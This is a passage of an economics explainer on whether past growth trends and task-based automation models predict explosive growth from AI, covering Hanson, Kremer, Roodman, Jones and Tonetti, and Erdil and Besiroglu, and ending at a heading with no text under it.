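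To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be similar to past ones. Farming grew about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry about 144 times faster than farming. He added a third comparison from before human history. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. The change would come with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, growth is 6 per cent above its previous rate in the first noticeable year, and less than 0.4 per cent above it the year before. Within six years of that first sign, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

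The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on the choice of formula. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four eras, which has an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 for the version above, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. His dates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, and three of them had already passed when he wrote.

Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum gave 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-era version, which he preferred, gave only 22-fold because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. His preferred version has since been wrong about growth too. Its parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as growth sped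 up toward a 6.3-year doubling time. In David Roodman's later series, output only doubled. The two series measure output differently, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to measurement.

Hanson's confidence has varied. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts more firmly that within a century or so, the economy will switch in under five years to doubling every month or faster.

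### One accelerating trend

The other reading doesn't divide past growth into eras. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains a million years of population growth with a single feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas and the resulting technology feeds more people. The loop speeds up because an idea takes the same resources to invent however many people use it.

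Let P be population, A technology and s land's share of income. With the amount of land fixed, output is

$$Y = A P^{1-s}$$

and income per person is A divided by P to the power s. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows until income falls to a fixed level ȳ at which people just replace themselves. This gives

$$P = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/s}$$

With s at one third, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. He also assumes that each person has the same chance g of inventing something, so that technology grows at the rate gP. Together these give

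$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{g}{s} P$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is the r = 2 case of the basic growth equation. Kremer's figures follow it roughly until the middle of the twentieth century:

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth to the next date in his data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
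| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1750, world population rose 180-fold and its growth rate rose about 100-fold. The growth rate follows population much less closely over shorter periods. In AD 1, the world had more than three times as many people as in 1000 BC, but its population was growing less than half as fast.

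As a second test, Kremer compared societies that had no possible contact with one another and found that technology and population grew faster in those that had started with more people. This test does not depend on the shape of a single curve.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied the same idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Economists usually assume that investment adds to capital but that technology grows on its own. Roodman shows that growth accelerates if part of output also goes into technology. In a simple example, output equals technology times the other inputs, and technology and every other input start at one unit. If each generation adds an amount equal to its output to every stock, output grows from 1 to 4, 36 and then 1,764.

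In Roodman's fitted equation, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B. B equals r − 1, where r is the exponent in the basic growth equation, so Kremer's model has a B of 1 for population. In a reply to Garfinkel, a critic of such models, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which is high enough to produce a singularity.

Roodman's main addition is a random term. Chance pushes growth up or down at every moment, which changes the size of the economy that later growth starts from, so a plague or an early invention can affect all later growth. In one of his simulated histories, output explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it has not exploded by AD 5000. Starting from the actual level of output in 2019, the median date of divergence is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either side. This range covers uncertainty in estimating the median, assuming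 the equation is right.

He does not expect infinite output. The equation ignores the time new ideas take to spread, and when he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the singularity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash.

### Recent growth has fallen below the curve

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960 and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. Population diverged from their curve almost at once. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) attributes the change to the demographic transition, in which people began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. The transition breaks the link in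 Kremer's loop between better technology and more people.

Kremer addressed this with a more general version of his model, in which population responds to technology with a delay, so incomes can rise for a while, and people have fewer children at high incomes. The model then produces both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown. It also removes the reason to extrapolate the acceleration, unless something other than births can increase the number of minds working on new ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do so. If it did, an economy could turn output into researchers again, this time by building computers. Past growth is then evidence about what can happen when output produces more researchers and their ideas raise output further, but it doesn't show when AI will restore that loop.

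Output has also fallen behind the trend. Roodman checked his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then calculating how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions each time, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the differences were due only to random shocks, the results should have been spread evenly across the percentiles.

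The shortfall matters a great deal for the projected date. Without the random term, the time left before the singularity in Roodman's equation is

$$\text{time left} = \frac{1}{B \times \text{current growth rate}}$$

With B at 0.55, a singularity in 2047 requires output to have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. But output had taken 19 years to double, which is 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the formula gives a date of about 2069.

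In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano addresses the slowdown by suggesting that time be counted in doublings of the economy instead of years, because little happened in most ancient centuries. By that count, periods of rapid acceleration make up about half of history, and forty years of slowing growth look less like a permanent change. He sketched a future in which the economy doubles in 20 years, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, but had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. However, counting in doublings also gives recent evidence more weight. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, as Christiano supposes elsewhere, it doubled only 2.3 times in 17 centuries. It doubled once in the 19 years after 2000, and growth did not accelerate over that period.

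Some economists now doubt that even steady exponential growth describes modern productivity. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first and by 1 per cent fifty years later. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods (this Jones is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the recipe model). For the distant past, Philippon's model gives a series of straight lines with different slopes, so it still divides history into eras.

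### How much the ancient figures can support

The evidence that growth accelerated before 1700 comes from later estimates rather than records made at the time. Kremer took most of his population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output figures are not a separate check, because they are calculated from population estimates. Roodman's first output figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and De Long built his series on Kremer's population figures. Equitable Growth reproduces De Long's warning that estimates can agree without being correct.

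Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines how far such data can be relied on. It tests the claim that growth rose in step with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The work left Garfinkel with less reason to expect explosive growth. In the discussion below the essay, he reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population up to 1700 and getting an exponent B somewhere between about -0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, but is well below Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because the data are so poor. He notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

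Christiano replied that a regression on noisy growth rates is a poor test, and that comparing the two ends of the period is better. If output did grow fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before AD 1. Kremer's population figures rise only 42-fold over that time, so growth must have sped up. Christiano then showed that much of the case for early acceleration depends on the uncertain estimate for AD 1. If that estimate is wrong and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which he found far more plausible.

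Roodman raised a different objection, that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1 when any value above zero is enough for a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's regression could not exclude zero. Roodman also accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and said he put significant weight on all of them being over.

### The same record, different forecasts

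Choosing between eras and a trend affects the projected date, the speed and the warning signs.

| Reading of the past | When growth next changes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, three eras | 2067 to 2120, or already overdue | Output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Hanson, sum of four eras | 2032 to 2162, or already overdue | Output doubles every 18 days to 4 years |
| Roodman, one trend | Speeds up continuously, diverging around 2047 | Unknown, because the equation fails before then |
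| Philippon, additive growth | No change expected | Productivity growth slowly falls in percentage terms |

Dates from a single trend also depend on which years are fitted. Hanson's own single-trend fit reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10 per cent. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) gives 2052, plus or minus ten years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fits shorter periods: growth between AD 500 and 1000 implies a divergence around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century.

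Christiano's test clearly separates the two readings. On a smooth path to 2047 with Roodman's exponent, each doubling of output takes about two thirds as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, the doublings take roughly 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.3 years, and then less than one. That is a slow takeoff, and people can check it early because output should double by about 2028, whereas at 3 per cent a year it will have risen by only 30 per cent.

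The next era in Hanson's forecast would be a fast takeoff. If the economy were growing at its present rate when that era began, output would rise by less than half in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. Growth within an era does not indicate when the next will start, so a slowdown beforehand would not count against the forecast, which makes it harder to refute.

History may hold precedents for such a jump. AI Impacts looked for cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and points to the period between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Kremer's figures contain another case just afterwards, with population doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Both cases depend on the weakest data in the record.

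Separate eras need not mean a fast takeoff, however. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about 10, so people would see the acceleration coming.

Neither reading has much independent evidence behind it. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says that past changes in growth have only a handful of causes. His forecast of the next speed-up uses three ratios, one of which compares output with the size of animal brains. The other evidence is also thin, since two of the ratios use a doubling time for the hunting era that depends on two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The dozens of points along the trend's curve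 support it less than they seem to, because they come from one history in which each level of output grew out of the last.

Regions that developed separately, such as Kremer's isolated societies, are the best source of further cases. Garfinkel collected studies that estimate ancient populations from radiocarbon dates. These studies suggest that farming set off distinct accelerations in different places, which would favour modelling growth as a series of eras. But he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the studies are almost completely uninformative.

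With so little evidence, one option is to trust none of the curves. On this view, which the Coefficient Giving report calls the ignorance perspective, growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so it could speed up again. The report also notes that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Christiano summarises what history implies about an imminent takeoff as "maybe, maybe not". He still considers that a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and he looks at what is happening in the technology for anything more definite.

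## Modelling production when machines take over tasks

To study what happens when machines take over some kinds of work and leave the rest to people, economists divide production into tasks. Curves fitted to past growth cannot show this, because they treat the economy as a single quantity whose growth depends on its own size. A bakery, for example, has to mix dough, bake it and serve customers, and at any time machines do some of these tasks and people do the others. Automation moves a task from labour to capital, and economists who use this model treat AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old.

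### From tasks to total output

The economist Joseph Zeira published a simple version in 1998. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task, one unit of capital does the same for any automated task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Total output then follows the textbook production function, Y = AK^αL^(1−α), except that α now measures the importance of the tasks that machines do. If people invest a constant share of output, output per worker grows in the long run at

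$$\frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1 per cent, growth is 1.5 per cent a year when machines do a third of the work, 2 per cent when they do half, and 10 per cent when they do nine tenths.

History does not fit this. Machines took over a great many tasks in the twentieth century, yet growth and capital's share of income in the United States stayed roughly stable for most of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, keep Zeira's tasks but set the elasticity of substitution between them below 1. (One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, who built the recipe model.) If β is the share of tasks that machines do and σ is the elasticity, output is

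$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β. Labour spreads over the others, so each gets L/(1−β). The exponents then combine the two so that the scarcer one matters more. With σ at 0.5 the equation becomes much simpler:

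$$Y = \frac{A}{\beta^2/K + (1-\beta)^2/L}$$

Suppose A is 1 and the economy has one unit of labour and four of capital. Output is 1 if people do everything, 3.2 if machines do half the tasks and 5 if they do 80 per cent. At 90 per cent it falls to 4.7, because the capital is spread so thinly that an automated task gets less than half as much input as a human one. Firms would therefore stop at 80 per cent until they had more machines. Automating a task raises output only if the economy has enough capital to do the task better than the workers it replaces.

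### When one task becomes unlimited

Now take just two equally important tasks, with half the workers on each and an elasticity of 0.5. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, output is

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X_1 + 1/X_2}$$

Both amounts start at 1, so output is 1. A machine then does an unlimited amount of the first task, so 1/X₁ shrinks to zero. If the workers on the second task carry on as before and the others stop working, output at most doubles. If the others move to the second task and do it equally well, X₂ doubles too and output at most quadruples. A better machine for the first task can't raise output past these limits.

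Economists call the second task a weak link. The idea owes much to Kremer's O-ring model of economic development. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the model's name to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. No other part of the shuttle, however good, could make up for the failed seals.

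### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change what people spend money on. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of services that improve slowly grows. When machines make food much cheaper, people buy only a little more of it and spend the savings elsewhere. Spending shifts to whatever remains hard to automate, and overall growth comes to depend on how fast those activities improve.

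The task model reproduces this. With one unit of labour, four of capital and machines doing half the tasks, as before, output is 3.2, and the owners of capital receive 20 per cent of it. If capital grows 25-fold but machines take over no new tasks, output rises only to 3.96, and capital's share falls to 1 per cent. Machines do far more of each of their tasks, but the price of what they produce falls so far that the owners earn almost nothing.

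Automating more tasks, by contrast, pushes capital's share of income up. If machines' share of the tasks rises from a half to five sixths while capital grows 25-fold, capital keeps its 20 per cent and output reaches 28.8. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at 2 per cent a year. Capital's share rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even as the share of tasks done by people falls towards zero.

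That would explain how growth could stay steady through two centuries of automation. But the simulation includes no other kind of technical progress, which Aghion and colleagues call too extreme, since people also build better machines for tasks already automated. If they include such progress, growth is generally no longer steady. They also describe a rival explanation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones. Steady growth in the past is consistent with both explanations, so we cannot tell from it which will hold as AI spreads.

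### How much a weak link holds back

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for the largest possible gain from automating part of the economy. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table applies it to four shares. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output. The one-third share is a rough figure for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer.

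| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti favour an elasticity (σ) of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1 per cent richer, and unlimited cognitive work would make it about 19 per cent richer (their preliminary draft gives 18). These gains are small for infinite productivity, but they depend heavily on σ. The three values in the table are all below 1, so each describes an economy with weak links, yet the gain from unlimited cognitive work ranges from 19 per cent to more than 200 per cent.

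The formula also leaves the freed workers idle, as in the first version of the two-task example. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and capital each earn a third of national income. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by about 48 per cent if all the cognitive workers took up manual tasks and did them as well as the people already there, compared with 19 per cent if they stayed idle. The 48 per cent figure is too high because many cognitive workers would be worse at manual tasks than existing manual workers, but 19 per cent is too low if any of them retrain.

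The bottom row shows that if it took ten years to make 95 per cent of the economy's tasks unlimited, output would grow by 14 per cent a year over that decade at σ = 0.3 and by 35 per cent a year at σ = 0.5. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this as one of three arguments for explosive growth, reasoning that fast enough automation produces a surge in output, even if the surge later ends. Weak links limit how far output can rise, but if that limit is several times today's output, growth can still be extraordinary for some years.

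### When machines can do everything

If machines can do every task, no weak link remains and labour drops out of the production function. Output is simply

$$Y = AK$$

where A is now the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. If people save a share s of output and invest it, and capital loses a share δ of its value each year, output grows at

$$sA - \delta$$

With a savings rate (s) of 25 per cent, depreciation of 5 per cent and annual output per unit of capital (A) of one third, the growth rate is 8.3 minus 5, or about 3 per cent. That is no faster than the world economy grows now, even though machines do all the work. With the same savings and depreciation rates, growth of 30 per cent a year requires sA to be 35 per cent, and so A to be 1.4. A machine would have to produce its own value in under nine months instead of three years.

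If people saved half of output, A would need to be only 0.7 for output to grow by 30 per cent a year. Without higher saving, the machines that replace workers have to be very cheap for what they produce, or become so. Aghion and colleagues let A keep growing at a rate g, so output grows at the rate g + sA − δ. If A starts at one third, with the original savings rate and the same depreciation, growth reaches 30 per cent a year after 69 years if A rises by 2 per cent a year, and after 11 years if it rises by 10 per cent.

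Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the first AI systems able to replace workers might already be cheap enough. In their model, AI workers and human workers together make up labour, and firms can buy more AI workers with part of what the economy saves. The model has no technical progress at all. Using figures for the US economy, they find that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

$$\text{cost of one AI worker} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

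To estimate that cost, they start from a rough guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. At the hardware prices of the time, that much computation cost about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves 20 per cent of its output, an ordinary rate. Growth of 30 per cent at that savings rate means a dollar of capital yields about $1.50 of output a year, slightly more than the $1.40 in the simpler model. The return is so high because a $15,000 machine does the work of an average American employee.

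Several things could lower this growth estimate. The $15,000 covers chips and electricity but no robot body, and much of the work people do is physical. It also assumes software as efficient as the brain. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth in their model would be about 6 per cent a year at the same savings rate. They also assume that capital loses far less than 30 per cent of its value a year. If it lost 20 per cent, because chips soon become outdated, growth of 30 per cent would shrink to 10. But the estimate could also be too low, because it holds hardware prices constant although they have fallen for decades. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, computers keep improving, and Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth jumps from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate of that improvement, which Hanson put at 40 per cent.

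Their remaining argument adds the discovery of new ideas. It uses semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. Estimates for the US economy suggest that 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. If AI replaces labour in both production and research, the economy can expand all its inputs by investing. Growth then keeps accelerating if 1 per cent more capital raises output by more than 0.68 per cent, because the two effects then add up to more than 1. Even if a fixed supply of land limited the effect of capital to 0.9 per cent, the sum would be 1.22. The argument depends on how well machines can do research, and Cunningham and colleagues expect research to have weak links too.

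### The evidence on substitution

The case for strong weak links begins with estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one replaces the other. Almost all of these estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey whose preferred estimate is 0.3 and two recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat such figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also capture firms handing tasks over to machines when wages rise.

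Computers provide a second piece of evidence that the elasticity is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have kept growing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this pattern to the work that computers leave to people. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He also points out that electrification, the car and the internet all left US growth at its long-run rate of about 2 per cent a year.

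Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from extending machines to new tasks. They find that if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even though machines would have kept improving. The calculation assumes weak links, with an elasticity of 0.3, so the result is not independent evidence for them. With an elasticity of 0.1 the figure is 57 per cent, and with 0.5 it is 134 per cent, which means that productivity would have fallen.

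The data on automation are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. From these estimates they conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points a year. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary.

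Those who expect explosive growth can accept these estimates, because the estimates all describe machines that needed people alongside them. Once AI can do the remaining human tasks, firms can buy more of every input. If the number of AI workers and the amount of other capital both grow by 30 per cent, output grows by 30 per cent, whether the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3 or 3. The elasticity limits growth only while some input stays scarce, so estimates from economies with scarce labour cannot show how fast output would grow once labour is no longer scarce.

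The reply is correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the premise that AI will do everything, and no historical data bear on that premise. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the record of semi-endogenous theory, which fits the long acceleration of economic growth before the twentieth century, the end of that acceleration when population growth slowed, and the fact that no rich economy has sustained growth much above the fastest rates of population growth. These facts are evidence that more people produce more ideas, but they don't show whether machines can replace people. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are applying growth models beyond the conditions in which the models have been tested, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

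They also complained in 2023 that many arguments for bottlenecks came without numbers. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied some, and in both sides' models growth explodes once machines can do every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. The gap also comes partly from disagreement about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects it sooner than Jones does and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, far above Jones's fastest scenario.

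### Which tasks remain

Long-run growth depends on what happens to the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases. In the first, machines can never do some tasks, say 5 per cent of them. Output still rises a great deal, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year. In the second, machines take over the last task at some date, and growth explodes. In the third, people always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero. Growth can explode or stay finite in this case, depending on how quickly machines improve at the tasks they find hardest.

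Korinek and Suh (2024) classify tasks by complexity, and their scenarios differ in how complex human tasks can be. If complexity has a limit, machines that can handle ever more complex tasks will eventually reach it, and the economy becomes fully automated. If it has no limit, some tasks always remain beyond the machines, and the outcome depends on how much of the economy's work is highly complex. The more there is, the longer human labour remains scarce and valuable. If there is very little, the economy soon behaves almost as if machines did everything.

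Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them, rather than because the tasks are complex. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay with people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated house and playing professional sport. A better robot could take over the rewiring, but it could not replace the athletes if the audience pays to see people play. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that this kind of objection underrates AI that can replace human labour. They may be right about most services, but the machine's ability doesn't matter where customers want a person. How much this preference slows growth depends on how people spend their extra income. If they spend most of it on human company and human performance, these become the economy's weak links. If they would rather have more of what machines make, human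 services stay a small part of the economy and slow growth very little.

Inputs other than human labour can also be scarce. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. In the equations, a fixed amount of land acts like a fixed number of workers. If production requires land and the elasticity of substitution between land and all other inputs is below 1, output has a ceiling even when machines do all the work.

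### Finding the assumption behind a result

| Result | Assumption behind it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Huge progress in one field barely raises total output | Low elasticity between tasks, small share of costs | The value of σ, and whether freed workers move to other tasks |
| Growth speeds up for good while people still do some tasks | Elasticity of 1 or more | Inputs multiplied together, as in K^αL^(1−α) |
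| Growth rises, then falls back to a human pace | Machines can never do some essential tasks | An automated share that stops short of 100% |
| Growth passes 30% a year and stays there | Investment can replace all labour cheaply | An equation in which savings buy workers, and the cost of each one |

Many economists choose an elasticity of 1 for convenience, so the second row is easy to overlook. Aghion and colleagues show that with this elasticity, output can become infinite at a finite date if machines also do part of the research, even though people still do some of the work.

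The third and fourth rows depend on how well machines will eventually do the tasks they find hardest, which nobody has measured. Jones and Tonetti run their model for their three long-run cases, using settings they chose to illustrate the possibilities. All three cases match the same US data since 1950. When machines improve at their historical pace, the three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years.

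A reader can identify a model's type by multiplying capital by a million and holding labour fixed, either in a run of the model or in its production function. If output levels off, something other than capital limits production (a weak link). If output rises 100-fold, the model uses the textbook Cobb-Douglas function with α at one third. If output rises a millionfold, machines do everything, and their cost is the next number to look for.

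## Modelling research when AI does part of it

Research is also a kind of production, and machines can take over some of its tasks as they do in a bakery. But research changes its own future conditions. A loaf of bread makes the next loaf neither easier nor harder to bake, while a new idea can do either to the next idea. Charles Jones published the standard equation for this in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in the form

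$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where L is the number of researchers and A is the technology they improve.

The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two things that slow progress. λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them work on the same problems.

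β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At zero, every advance makes further advances easier in exact proportion, and a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. At 1, old ideas neither help nor hinder, so A rises by the same amount each year. Above 1, old ideas get in the way, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which requires

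$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } L$$

A one-off increase in the number of researchers therefore raises growth only temporarily. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 52 per cent faster at first. Growth then falls back to its old rate, leaving technology about 2.3 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an economy that also accumulates capital. Saving more or moving more workers into research makes the economy richer, but its long-run growth rate still depends on population growth.

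### Ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence for the second brake comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* splits growth into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher yields, and tracks both across a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially in every case, while research productivity fell sharply. Conversable Economist (2020) similarly describes the number of researchers multiplying while productivity growth rises and falls only by small amounts.

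Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. Doubling a chip's density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its number of researchers roughly every ten years to keep pace with Moore's law.

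These figures cannot show how much of the fall in research productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find and how much from a larger workforce duplicating more effort. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so the ratio is about 5. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a given percentage increase in research effort produced far more progress in chips than in the wider economy.

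### Replacing researchers with compute and algorithms

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. How many of them a laboratory can run depends on how much compute it has and how efficiently its algorithms use it. If H is compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, then L becomes H times A:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (HA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = H^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This substitution assumes an algorithm that halves the cost of training an AI system also halves the cost of running that system as a researcher. It also assumes that every improvement helps the AI researchers immediately, although a laboratory would first have to train a new system.

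The growth rate is now H^λ A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, it rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate by λ per cent by adding AI researchers, but lowers it by β per cent by using up easy ideas.

Let λ be 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.1, a rise of about 7 per cent. If β is 0.7, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7 per cent. The table shows how long successive doublings take if efficiency starts out tripling every year.

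| Doublings of efficiency | Years if β = 0.5 | Years if β = 0.6 | Years if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 27.3 |

When β is 0.5, the equation reaches a singularity after 9.1 years. But the first doubling takes only about two weeks longer when β is 0.7, so an observer inside a laboratory could not tell the two cases apart at that stage.

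Holding compute fixed shows whether AI progress could accelerate on its own, but laboratories keep buying chips. If compute grows steadily and λ is less than β, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at λ/(β−λ) times that of compute. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.7, efficiency would grow six times as fast as compute, so if compute doubled every two years, efficiency would double every four months. With human researchers and the same exponents, efficiency would grow only 0.86 times as fast as the number of researchers. Automation could therefore greatly speed up progress even if the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is not met.

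Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test of whether λ exceeds β, which compares the past growth rates of algorithm quality and research inputs. If quality has grown faster, λ/β is above one, and the loop should accelerate once AI does the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the ratio is probably above one for software.

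The test assumes that AI researchers duplicate one another's work as much as people do. If λ is 0.6, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 16 times as fast. A laboratory could instead run the same number of AI researchers at a higher speed, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson, which might waste less effort. But a million copies of one AI system may think more alike than a million people and so duplicate more. Data on human researchers cannot show which effect is larger.

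### Counting every feedback loop

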